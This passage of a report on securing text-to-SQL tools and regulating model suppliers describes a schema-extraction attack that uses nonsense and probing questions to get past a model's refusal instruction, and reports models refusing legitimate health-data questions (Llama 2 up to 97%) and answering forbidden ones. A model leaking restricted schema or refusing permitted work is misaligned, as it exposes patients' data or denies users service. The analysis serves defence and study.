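| Llama 3 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, told to refuse | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Code Llama, fine-tuned for SQL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

When the system used GPT-4, the attacker found nearly all the table names on both collections, but far fewer columns on BIRD. A larger first batch of inputs closed much of that gap, raising the column score from 0.35 with 50 inputs to 0.46 with 100 and 0.60 with 300.

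Spider and BIRD are public, so their schemas might have been in the models' training data. To rule this out, Klisura and Rios made 100 new databases, and GPT-4's score for table names was even higher, at 0.998. But they had used GPT-4 both to draft the new schemas and to reconstruct them, so the names may have been easy for it to predict because they followed its own style.

### Why telling the model to refuse does so little

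The protective instruction told the model to answer "N/A" to nonsense, to questions unrelated to the database, and to any attempt to get information about the schema. On GPT-4, it worked well against crude attempts. The score for table names on Spider fell from 0.47 to 0.04 for a single direct request for the schema, and from 0.65 to 0.01 for meaningless text alone.

The mixed first batch still scored 0.73, and the follow-up questions raised this to 0.77. Many questions about patients or orders are neither nonsense nor openly about the schema, and a correct answer must contain real table and column names. Better wording in the prompt can't prevent this while the tool shows users the SQL and the prompt contains names they shouldn't see.

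An instruction also depends on the model following it each time, and the model's response can change when the attacker rephrases the question. On the 100 new databases, the same instruction lowered GPT-4's score for table names only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.983.

Listing a user's permissions in the prompt has a similar weakness. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models refused forbidden questions when told which tables and columns each user could see. Having a model check each finished query against the permissions raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score for refusals on BIRD from 0.70 to 0.85. But even with this check, the score fell from 0.90 with short lists to 0.69 with long ones. A hospital with hundreds of tables would need long lists.

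### Larger databases and newer models

The attack was tested on small databases, but real ones can have hundreds or thousands of tables. Klisura and Rios report that, with the protective instruction, GPT-4's score dropped sharply on databases with ten or more tables. A lower score means that the attack recovered less, so this result doesn't support their interpretation that the instruction works less well on large databases. An attacker would probably need far more questions to map a hospital's whole database, though a few dozen might be enough to map the part that interests them.

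The models are also old. OpenAI shut down GPT-4 in October 2026, and newer models should be better at following an instruction to refuse. No published test of 2025 or 2026 models seems to repeat the full attack, but two come close.

In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question together with a user's role and permissions. They counted a violation if the model used a table, column or operation the user wasn't entitled to, or answered a question it should have refused. Their third collection, LiveSQLBench, has larger databases and includes requests to change data.

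| Model | Violations, Spider | Violations, BIRD | Violations, LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% | 29.7% | 25.4% |

A model that ignored permissions would violate them on about two-thirds of the BIRD questions, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 prevented most violations. The latest models may do better. But an attacker can keep asking, so a safeguard that fails one time in ten will soon let a violation through.

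The other test is closer to a product. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, sent 90 adversarial prompts to two agents that answer questions about Amazon's supply-chain forecasts. They found ten cases in which an agent leaked details of its schema. Ordinary tests of whether the agents worked had found none of these leaks. The agent with the richer schema had four times as many security failures as the other.

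### Showing the model only what the user may see

Klisura and Rios recommend giving the model only the parts of the schema that the current user is allowed to see. When a clerk asks a question, the hospital tool would look up the clerk's role and leave `hiv_status` out of the prompt. Some products already support this. In Tursio, for example, administrators can limit each group of users to certain tables and columns. But Mishra and colleagues' tool loads one schema at startup and uses it for everyone, and they describe a version for separate roles only as a possible extension.

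Fei and colleagues tested this approach on the 1,534 BIRD questions, with mixed results. DeepSeek V3.2 used forbidden columns in an average of 495 queries when given the full schema and 245 when given only the permitted parts. GPT-5 mini's count rose from 69 to 144, even though it was no longer shown those columns.

Presumably the models guessed these names from the wording of the question, common naming habits or memory of a public benchmark. In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reconstructed missing tables, columns and links more often when the remaining names gave clues, which supports the idea that models can fill gaps from context. For example, a patient number in the admissions table suggests a table of patients.

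A model's guess at a table or column name leaks information only if the system confirms it, since the attacker could have made the same guess. Some databases return different errors for a column that doesn't exist and a column the user can't read, so the tool should show users the same message for both.

The more serious problem is that the model may answer when it should refuse. When GPT-5 mini saw only the permitted columns, it answered 266 forbidden questions using those columns alone, up from 126. A clerk who asks how many HIV-positive patients the hospital admitted might get a count based on the diagnosis column, with no sign that the tool lacked the right data. The builder should therefore test unanswerable questions separately for each role, since a question the tool can answer for one role may be unanswerable for another.

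### Enforcing permissions in the database

Access rules in the database don't depend on the model's judgement, because they apply to every query however the user phrased the question. Fei and colleagues argue that the database should keep enforcing these rules even if models improve. For this to work, the tool has to query the database with the permissions of the person asking. If it uses one powerful account for everybody, the database can't apply different rules to a clerk and a consultant. Mishra and colleagues' tool connects with a read-only account, which stops users from changing data but not from reading data they shouldn't see.

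Database permissions protect rows better than table and column names, because a tool may show the user a query before the database rejects it. The tool should therefore check each query before displaying it. Ordinary code can do this with a parser that lists every table and column in the query. Fei and colleagues used the parser SQLGlot to work out which permissions each query needed.

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes software that stops a model from writing the names of forbidden columns. The software tracks which part of the query the model is writing and removes those names from the possible next words. In tests of three open-weight models on three sets of questions, no query broke the access rules. When the researchers told the models the rules without blocking any words, between 2% and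 41% of queries on one of the sets broke them, depending on the model.

The method also allows more precise rules than a ban. A hospital could let nurses use `hiv_status` to filter a count but not to list patients' results. The nurse's question about last month would still work, even though its SQL would contain the column's name.

With this protection, the share of queries with correct results on the two smaller models was 5 to 18 points lower than with prompting methods. The guarantee covers only part of the SQL language and one query at a time. The software needs to change the model's word probabilities as the model writes, so the researchers could use it only on open-weight models. A builder who calls a provider's closed model has to check the finished query instead.

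### What hiding the SQL costs

Hiding the SQL removes the attacker's best source. Klisura and Rios didn't measure how much of the schema an attacker could recover from query results alone, but it would be harder, because a number or a list of patients doesn't contain the exact table and column names. An attacker could still ask how many patients have an HIV test on record and learn from the reply that the hospital records these tests.

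Users who check the SQL would lose their main way of finding mistakes if they saw only the result. In the Oracle study, 487 of the 500 queries ran when the model had the schema, but 174 of those returned the wrong result without an error message.

However, the SQL is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. In the Amazon study, a domain expert initially passed wrong answers in nine of 72 test cases, including five with a faulty filter in the SQL. An automatic grader given the query text and a description of the correct filter caught all five. Language-model graders given the query text caught 89% of the 28 SQL errors in the whole set.

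A builder can therefore hide SQL from users and still let an automatic grader and the hospital's database staff read it. This would matter little to a nurse who doesn't know SQL and a lot to an analyst, but the analyst probably already has permission to see most of the schema. The simplest rule is to show a query only to users who are allowed to see every table and column in it. If the prompt includes only the tables and columns the user is allowed to see, nearly every query will meet this condition.

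The tool can also describe the query in words, such as "patients with a positive HIV status admitted between 1 and 30 November". This lets a nurse catch a wrong date or a missing condition. The description hides the exact table and column names from an intruder but still shows what kinds of data the hospital records.

### Slowing an attacker down

The attack needs many questions, so limiting how many each user can ask would delay it. At 20 questions a day, the basic attack of 80 questions would take four days, and the version with 300 initial inputs and 30 follow-ups would take about 17. Klisura and Rios didn't test a limit. One this strict would frustrate busy staff, and an attacker could use several accounts to get around it. The delay mainly helps if someone checks the logs for signs of probing, such as meaningless inputs or questions about tables unrelated to the user's job.

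Harmless-looking questions can also reveal protected data when an attacker combines the answers. *SafeNLIDB*, a paper by Liu, Chen and colleagues from the AAAI 2026 AI conference, gives the example of a school that forbids users to see which students have a learning disability. A user asks for all the students' names and then for the names of students with no recorded disability. Permissions that apply to each query separately don't prevent this leak, because each list is allowed but the names missing from the second are those of the students with a disability.

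Liu and colleagues trained small open-weight models to read the rules and the earlier questions with their SQL, then decide whether the next answer would break the rules. The best model was right 84.6% of the time on the researchers' own benchmark, compared with 79.1% for GPT-4o, and it recognised 96% of attacks like the one on the school. On other researchers' benchmark, it was right only 64.4% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-4o. Fixed-rule methods scored between 35% and 41% there, worse than random guessing.

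The best model also refused about 16% of the harmless requests in its own benchmark. At that rate, a tool that handles 5,000 harmless questions a day would refuse about 800 of them. The rate should be lower in practice, because some of the benchmark's harmless requests are rewritten attacks and look more suspicious than a nurse's questions. Even so, a hospital would do better to have staff review flagged conversations than to block them automatically.

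The detector would need more work to catch schema inference. The researchers designed it to protect data in the rows and report its performance over conversations of up to three rounds, while Klisura and Rios's attack used 80 questions.

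## MaskSQL: hiding names and values from the model provider

A text-to-SQL tool that hides its queries from users can still send table and column names to the model provider in every prompt. MaskSQL replaces those names, and any database values in the question, with neutral symbols before the prompt leaves the builder's computers. Abedini and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS, an AI conference, in 2025. In their tests, it answered far fewer questions correctly than the same remote model did when given the real names. The provider could probably still have read or guessed about half of the sensitive words.

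### One question before and after masking

The paper's example is a doctor's question about the same three tables that the imagined hospital tool uses.

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many patients did the New York Hospital admit with HIV status as positive? | How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2? |
| Added notes | None | V1 belongs to column C7, and V2 to column C3 |
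| First table | *Patients*: pid, name, hiv_status, diagnosis, treatment | T1: C1 to C5 |
| Second table | *Hospital*: hid, name, address | T2: C6 to C8 |
| Third table | *Admissions*: aid, pid, hid, date | T3: C9 to C12 |

MaskSQL gets from one column to the other, and back again, in seven steps:

1. A small ranking model on the builder's computers scores each table and column for relevance to the question and drops the rest. In the experiments it kept four tables.
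2. A local language model looks for words that could be values in the database. It finds "New York Hospital" and "positive", and links them to the hospital's name and the HIV column.
3. The same model links the remaining words to tables and columns. "Admit" doesn't match any name exactly, so the model has to work out that it refers to *Admissions*.
4. Ordinary code replaces the linked words and the schema's names with symbols, and keeps a table of which symbol stands for what.
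5. The remote model writes a query over the symbols, and a second request asks it to check that query.
6. Ordinary code puts the real names and values back.
7. The software runs the query on the database, and the local model uses the result to correct any remaining errors.

For the doctor's question, the remote model returns a query like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(T1.C1)
FROM T3 JOIN T1 ON T3.C10 = T1.C1
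JOIN T2 ON T3.C11 = T2.C6
WHERE T1.C3 = 'V2' AND T2.C7 = 'V1';
```

Putting the names back turns `T1.C3 = 'V2'` into `hiv_status = 'positive'`. The example database stores HIV status as a number, so the local model has to change "positive" to 1. The remote model couldn't make this correction because it never received the word "positive". When Abedini and colleagues left out the correction step, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 35.3%. When they used the local model rather than ordinary code to put the names back, it fell to 34.3%.

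### What masking costs in accuracy

The experiment used 300 BIRD questions that need complicated SQL, such as nested queries or several joins. The local model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and the remote model was GPT-4.1. The token counts include tokens from both local and remote calls.

| Approach | Correct answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Local model, simple prompt | 34.3% | 1,380 |
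| Best method using only local models | 50.7% | 24,812 |
| MaskSQL, everything masked | 55.7% | 6,114 |
| MaskSQL, some categories masked | 62.7% | 6,757 |
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt, nothing masked | 75.7% | 1,352 |

Full masking lowered accuracy by 20 points, or 60 of the 300 questions, which is far more than chance would explain. It answered only 15 more questions correctly than the best local method, a 5-point advantage. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that advantage would run from about −3 to +13 points. Both methods answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could give a narrower interval, but the paper doesn't report one.

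Partial masking hid only words related to people's names, occupations and locations. It was 7 points more accurate than full masking, but in the doctor's question it would probably hide "New York Hospital" and leave "HIV status" and "positive" readable. Builders can write their own masking rules, so a hospital could hide its medical columns and leave dates and room numbers readable, but the accuracy of that version is unknown.

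A builder who uses masking still depends on a remote model that can change. After OpenAI shuts down GPT-4.1, a builder who copied this design will have to test the replacement on masked prompts, since a good score on prompts with real names wouldn't show how well the new model handles symbols.

### How much stays hidden

Abedini and colleagues measured privacy in two ways. First, GPT-4.1 marked the sensitive words in each question and people corrected its list. MaskSQL had replaced an average of 61.4% of those words. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 the masked question and schema and asked it to guess the original words. It failed on 75.5% of them.

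Multiplying the two (0.614 × 0.755) gives an estimate that about 46% of the sensitive words stayed hidden. The same calculation for partial masking gives roughly a quarter.

This is a rough estimate, partly because both figures are averages over questions. Suppose MaskSQL masks every sensitive word in one question and the attacker guesses them all, while in another it masks only 20% and the attacker guesses none. The averages are 60% masked and 50% unguessed, which multiply to 30%, but the share that stayed hidden is 0% in the first question and 20% in the second, or 10% on average. The two figures also count different words, because the guessing test includes any harmless words that MaskSQL masked by mistake and the masking figure does not.

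The guessing test probably makes masking look safer than it is. It counts a guess as correct only if it matches the original exactly, so guessing "patient" instead of "patients" counts as a failure. Even when the researchers masked every sensitive word on their checked list, GPT-4.1 recovered about 14% of them from the context. A newer model would probably recover more.

The paper measures each question separately, but a provider that keeps prompts can combine them. Suppose staff ask five questions that mention HIV status, and the local model masks the phrase 61% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it masks the phrase in all five is 0.61^5, or about 8%. Real mistakes probably cluster, because the model misses the same awkward phrase every time, but a column that appears in many questions is still likely to leak eventually.

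The score also gives every word equal weight. In a question about patient 1234's diabetes, failing to mask "diabetes" reveals only that someone at the hospital has a common disease, while failing to mask "1234" as well reveals which patient has it. The builder could reduce this risk by keeping a fixed list of terms and number formats that must never leave the hospital, and having ordinary code search each masked prompt for them before sending it.

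Some design choices favour privacy over accuracy. Leaving out the separate search for values raised the share of words masked to 64.5% and the share that resisted guessing to 82.2%. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points, or seven questions, which could be due to chance. A hospital might reasonably prefer the version without this search.

Masking works for writing queries because the remote model needs the relations between names more than the names themselves. It would be much less useful for summarising a patient's treatment, because the model needs the medical content. The software restores the real names before showing a query, so masking doesn't stop the tool from leaking its schema to users.

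### Legitimate questions that models refuse

Sensitive-looking names can also stop a tool from working. Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Refused-SQL*, built 319 health-care databases from public datasets and had a language model add personal columns such as email addresses and dates of birth. They wrote 15 questions for each database, some asking for personal or medical details, and put them to seven models. They counted every refusal as a mistake because they thought the database should control who may see the data.

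Llama 2 refused up to 97% of the questions when its instructions included a long passage about safe and ethical behaviour. With the same instructions, it refused 58% of questions that involved no personal data, apparently because the schema contained personal columns. Llama 3 refused up to 18% and Llama 3.1 up to 9%, while Phi-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini stayed below 1%.

These figures overstate how often a user would get a refusal, because the researchers asked each question five times and counted it as refused if any answer was a refusal. A rate of 9% could therefore mean that as few as 2% of individual requests were refused.

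Telling the models that the user had permission to see the data more than doubled refusals in almost all settings, perhaps because it resembled an attempt to bypass their safety training. The models usually refused less often when the prompt included example rows from the tables. But a hospital that wants to protect its patients can't send real rows, so it would have to invent some.

Masking might reduce refusals, since the model would receive C3 instead of `hiv_status`. Abedini and colleagues don't report refusals, so this is a guess, and any sensitive words that the local model missed could still trigger one. A simpler remedy is to shorten the safety instructions. Llama 2's average refusal rate fell from 78% to 6% when a single sentence replaced the long instructions. The builder can also leave out columns that the question doesn't need, or choose another model. The other models' low refusal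 rates suggest that few builders would need masking for this purpose alone, but rates varied so much between models that it is worth testing any new model with questions about personal data.

Masking would also prevent the remote model from refusing improper requests. A clerk's request for the names of all HIV-positive patients would reach the model as a request for C2 from T1. That makes it more important for the database to enforce each user's permissions.

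### Stronger local models

A builder can avoid the provider altogether by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. Mishra and colleagues advise builders to consider this if their column names are sensitive. Local models performed poorly in the MaskSQL experiment, but it used small models from 2024 or earlier, and results from 2026 are considerably better.

*How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested older open-weight models with one plain prompt that listed only table and column names. *ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer model at the bank JPMorganChase and compared it with others on a public leaderboard. Both papers used all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set.

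| Model | Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | Plain prompt | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | Plain prompt | 54.9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Detailed prompt | 69.7% |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, 7 billion | Trained to write SQL | 70.7% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Trained to write SQL with database tools | 74.3% |

The Arctic model is the same size as the model MaskSQL runs locally to link words to names and correct the finished query. A builder who can run MaskSQL could therefore run a model that writes the whole query, without sending anything to a provider. The scores aren't directly comparable with MaskSQL's because the questions differ. But the gap between 70.7% and 55.7% is large, and BIRD's harder questions don't always lower the score. The untrained Gemma model correctly answered 74.9% of the questions BIRD labels as challenging and 69.3% of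 the simple ones.

Local models can also use information that a privacy-conscious builder would withhold from a provider. Kakkar and colleagues' prompt includes each column's meaning and range and some of its most common values. Their trained model can run test queries and search the stored values before answering, which helps it match a word like "positive" to a stored value of 1. With a hosted model, all those results would be sent outside the hospital.

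These scores partly reflect errors in BIRD. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, had experts check 2,500 of its training questions and found mistakes in 61%, many of them in the reference answers. A common mistake is counting duplicates. The MaskSQL paper's own HIV query does this, counting a patient twice if the hospital admitted them twice.

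Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6, a very large open-weight model, on their corrected data. It reached 93.0% on a corrected set of 498 BIRD questions, matching human accuracy. Few hospitals could run a model that large themselves. With the same method, a smaller model with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3%. At 16 bits each, its parameters alone take up 470 GB, which would fill the memory of about six 80 GB GPUs. Beskorovainyi ran the 32-billion-parameter model on one such GPU.

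Small specialised models may also do much worse on complicated company databases. Zhu and Choi tested several systems on 135 questions from Spider 2, a benchmark whose queries are about five times as long as BIRD's. Two systems built on specialised 32-billion-parameter models fell from 71% and 75% on the corrected BIRD questions to 10% and 11% on Spider 2. The best systems built on GPT-5.2 fell from about 82% to about 34%, and Zhu and Choi's 235-billion-parameter model fell from 87% to 37%. A hosted model might therefore be worth the trouble of masking if staff ask very complex questions, but Abedini and colleagues tested masking only on BIRD, and larger databases would give the local model more names to confuse.

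### Rented and protected hardware

A builder without its own GPUs can run an open-weight model in its cloud account. This removes the model provider and its logs, and lets the builder keep the same model for as long as it likes, but the cloud company still controls the machines. Beskorovainyi, who ran some of the tests on rented GPUs, notes that the argument about keeping control of data applies only to hardware the operator controls.

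Renting a GPU can cost less than paying per question if a tool is busy. At $2 an hour, an 80 GB GPU would cost $48 a day. Zhu and Choi estimate that the best GPT-5.2 system in their tests costs $0.056 per question, or $280 a day for 5,000 questions. At 200 questions a day, that system would cost about $11, while the GPU would still cost $48. Someone also has to maintain the rented server.

A builder can also use a provider's closed model through a cloud account. The builder then avoids the maintenance, but the prompts still go to the cloud company's servers in readable form, and their protection depends on the contract.

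Confidential computing is meant to keep prompts secret from the company that runs the machine by processing them in protected hardware. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the builder's software first requests proof of what the server is running. The server's processor and GPU return a report signed with keys that the manufacturer built into them. The software sends an encrypted prompt only if the fingerprint of the server's code matches the expected one, and the server decrypts the prompt inside the protected area. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support in its three latest generations of data-centre GPU.

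In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows two of NVIDIA's Blackwell platforms. Calculations on the GPU ran at almost full speed, but data moved more slowly between the processor and the GPU, so the servers handled 13–27% less work. A builder would need roughly 15–37% more hardware for the same traffic. Yin and Wang work for a company that sells confidential computing, so they have little reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

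| Arrangement | Who could read the prompts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masked prompts to a provider | The provider, apart from the words that stay hidden | 20 points of accuracy in the 2025 test |
| Provider's model in a cloud account | The cloud company | Usage fees |
| Open-weight model on rented GPUs | The cloud company | Rent and maintenance |
| Open-weight model on protected rented GPUs | Nobody outside the protected area, if the builder checks the proof | The same, with 15–37% more hardware |
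| Open-weight model on the builder's own GPUs | Only the builder | Buying and maintaining the hardware |

Protected hardware doesn't help if the approved code records prompts, so someone has to inspect that code and check the fingerprint again after each update. Someone also has to be willing to run the model on this hardware, which is easier to arrange with an open-weight model than with a closed one.

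The hospital should probably start by testing a local model on a few hundred of its own checked questions. If the model fails too many, the hospital can run a larger open-weight model on protected GPUs, which keeps the schema private without changing the prompt. Masking is worth trying if neither model is good enough, or if the hospital can afford only one small GPU and needs a hosted model for difficult queries. In that case, the tool can mask and send only the questions the local model can't answer, which reduces what the provider can collect.

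## DORA: what European financial firms must arrange with technology suppliers

Most builders can choose whether to test a fallback model or keep an up-to-date list of suppliers, but the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes many such precautions compulsory for banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union. The law has applied since January 2025 and deals with information and communication technology (ICT). The EU has about 22,000 financial firms, according to DORA's full text, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022).

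Suppose a mid-sized European bank has an assistant that reads loan applicants' payslips, tax returns and company accounts and drafts a summary for the loan officer. The assistant uses a hosted model, and the provider promises only 60 days' notice before it shuts a model down.

### Whether DORA covers access to a model

The contract rules apply to ICT services. DORA defines these as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to users on an ongoing basis, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission clarifies DORA definition of ICT services* (2025). In an official answer, EIOPA's *DORA030*, the European Commission says the definition is deliberately broad and each firm must assess the services it uses. The main exception is for technology that a regulated financial firm supplies as part of a regulated financial service.

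A model that a bank calls through an API every working day easily fits the definition, although the Commission's answer doesn't mention AI models and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law. BaFin, the German financial regulator, also places AI systems under DORA in its guidance, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025). The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) predicts that supervisors will use it as a benchmark. The bank should therefore treat model access as a covered service.

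If a bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the contract rules probably don't apply to the model's developer, because the developer provides no continuing service. They would apply to a company that rents GPUs to the bank, and the bank would still have to test and monitor the assistant as it does its other systems.

### Before the bank signs

The bank must keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and report to its supervisor on new ones at least once a year. The register must show whether each contracted service supports a "critical or important function", which is roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law.

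The bank's other duties depend on that classification. If loan officers could easily read the documents themselves, the bank might reasonably call the assistant a convenience. If lending would become much slower without it, the function is critical, and the bank must tell its supervisor about the planned contract and meet stricter rules on contract terms and exit plans. The rest of the example assumes that the function is critical.

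Before signing, the bank has to check that the provider is suitable, meets appropriate security standards and has no conflict of interest. It must also assess concentration risk, meaning whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends on it, or on a closely connected company, for other critical functions. A bank that keeps its accounts on Microsoft's cloud and also buys its model there would have to consider what happens if both fail at once.

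Adding a second model provider may not remove the concentration risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Amazon's and Google's infrastructure, so a failure at one cloud company could affect both the bank's main model and its fallback. DORA doesn't forbid this shared dependence, but the bank must weigh the costs and benefits of the alternatives and consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it, or its supervisor, from monitoring the service.

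If the bank buys a finished assistant from a software company, the model provider is a subcontractor, and the bank may learn of a shutdown only if the software company passes on the notice. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) points out that financial firms have to consider their dependence on model developers even without a direct contract.

### What the contract must contain

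Article 30 lists the required terms. Some apply to every ICT contract, and the others apply only where the service supports a critical or important function. The right-hand column gives ways the bank could apply them.

| Required term | Applies to | For the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the service, and whether the supplier may subcontract critical parts | All | Name the model snapshot, not just "access to models" |
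| Places where the supplier processes and stores data, with advance notice of changes | All | Keep applicants' documents in agreed regions |
| Return of data if the contract ends or the supplier fails | All | Cover uploaded files and fine-tuning examples |
| Termination rights and minimum notice periods | All | Let the bank leave if a change of model damages the service |
| Precise performance targets, in numbers and in quality | Critical | Cover errors in extracted figures as well as uptime |
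| Notice of anything that could materially affect the service | Critical | Cover shutdowns, moved aliases and new safety classifiers |
| Access, inspection and audit by the bank and its supervisor | Critical | Agree on what the auditors may see |
| An adequate transition period on exit | Critical | Keep the old model running while the bank moves |

The first row matters because providers usually retire a model without ending the customer's contract. They can do this because the customer can call a newer model the next day. If the contract promises only access to whatever models the provider offers, the provider could argue that the service never stopped and no transition period is due. Naming the snapshot in the contract makes that argument much harder.

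The bank must also be able to end the contract in cases such as a serious breach, a material change that could affect the service, or evidence of weak security. This right is of little use unless the bank has another way to get the service.

### Sixty days

DORA doesn't specify how many days an "adequate" transition period lasts, only that it should suit the complexity of the service. Sixty days may therefore be enough, depending on how much the bank has prepared.

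Suppose the provider announces a shutdown on 1 March, effective on 30 April. Rewriting and testing the prompts takes two weeks, as it did for Tursio once it had a procedure. Loan officers then compare the old and new models on live applications for three weeks, and the bank wants to finish two weeks before the shutdown so that it can still switch back. That adds up to 49 days, which leaves the bank 11 days to read the notice, choose a replacement and get it approved. If the rewriting took as long as it did in Tursio's first migration, it alone would use up all 60 days.

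The bank might be able to move to another model from the same provider in eleven days, but it could not vet a new provider, negotiate audit rights and inform the supervisor in that time. It therefore has to sign a contract with its fallback provider long before it needs to switch.

DORA requires this kind of preparation for critical functions. The bank needs a documented exit plan that it has tested, with alternatives it has already identified and a way to move its data. The plan must let it leave without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of service to clients. For the loan assistant, the plan should include:

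- a second model, with its own prompts and a signed contract, that the bank has tested on its own loan documents
- the first model's saved answers to those tests, for comparison
- a named person who receives shutdown notices, and a deputy
- a procedure for retrieving documents stored with the provider and then deleting them there
- a way to process applications without any model

The last item covers losses that come without notice, such as the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026. If the assistant handles 400 applications a day and a person takes 20 minutes to summarise each one, doing the work by hand would take about 133 hours a day, or 19 people working seven hours each. If the bank has only eight trained people, they can summarise about 170 applications a day, and the bank needs a rule for which to do first. Switching the assistant off for one day a year would show whether these estimates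 are realistic.

DORA also requires exit plans to cover a decline in the quality of a service, as well as shutdowns. Anthropic's server faults in 2025 fit that description fairly well. The bank can use its daily test results to decide when to switch to the fallback. According to Jones Day, BaFin acknowledges in its guidance that providers' frequent updates make language models harder to test than other systems, but it still expects financial firms to test them.

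### What no provider may be willing to offer

The bank can keep a register, test a fallback and write an exit plan whatever its provider does, but it needs the provider's agreement on contract terms. Apart from direct EU oversight of a few suppliers, DORA places the duties on the financial firm. Changing provider doesn't help if every provider offers similar standard terms.

Four of the terms look difficult. A provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to guarantee accuracy on one bank's loan documents, so the bank can measure quality itself but may have no right to a remedy if quality drops. Unrestricted audits would be awkward on servers that many customers share, although DORA lets the two sides agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights. A longer transition period would require the provider to keep an old model running for one or a few customers.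 Jones Day lists model portability among the contract terms in BaFin's guidance, but a provider of closed models won't hand over the weights, so a bank that has fine-tuned such a model can take away only its training examples.

A bank that can't get the required terms has no good legal excuse for signing anyway. It could try to persuade its supervisor that 60 days is adequate because its fallback is ready, or buy the same model through a cloud company that keeps it available longer, as AWS did with Claude 3 Haiku. If neither works, the bank can run an open-weight model itself. DORA expressly allows for bringing a service in-house, and for reading loan documents, running its own model may be the bank's most dependable exit, since no provider can retire the bank's copy.

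### Which suppliers the EU oversees directly

DORA also lets regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the regulation of banking, insurance and securities markets, designate these suppliers as "critical" and must update the list every year. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* sets four criteria: how far a large failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, how much their critical functions depend on it (including through subcontractors), and how hard it would be to replace.

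The authorities published the first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they started with the registers that financial firms keep and gave each supplier a chance to respond before the final decision. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list has 19 suppliers, including large cloud companies, data centres, network operators and makers of financial software. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

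OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, as Business Quarter confirmed on 3 December 2026, but the main cloud companies that resell their models are. The bank has a supplier under direct EU oversight if it buys Claude through AWS, but not if it buys from Anthropic. The oversight applies to how AWS runs its services, so it doesn't oblige Anthropic to give longer notice of a shutdown.

At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, though there is no timetable. A supplier can apply to be designated, and the authorities must decide within six months.

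For each critical supplier, one of the three authorities acts as lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations, including on how the supplier rolls out updates. A supplier that refuses to provide information, accept inspections or report what it has done about a recommendation faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that openly reports its decision not to follow a recommendation.

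Oversight is also weaker outside the EU. The lead overseer can inspect a site there only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities don't object. These limits would apply to an inspection at OpenAI or Anthropic in California. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts among risk managers about how much control EU regulators will have over US cloud companies.

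### Other rules on models

The EU's AI Act directly requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation about what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties, including on cybersecurity, which the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) describes as part of the framework that protects financial firms. The documentation would help the bank choose and test a model, but the duty to provide it sets no minimum notice before a shutdown.

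The Commission first used its powers to enforce the AI Act on model developers in August 2026. It demanded information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so the documentation that builders receive doesn't seem to have been its first priority.

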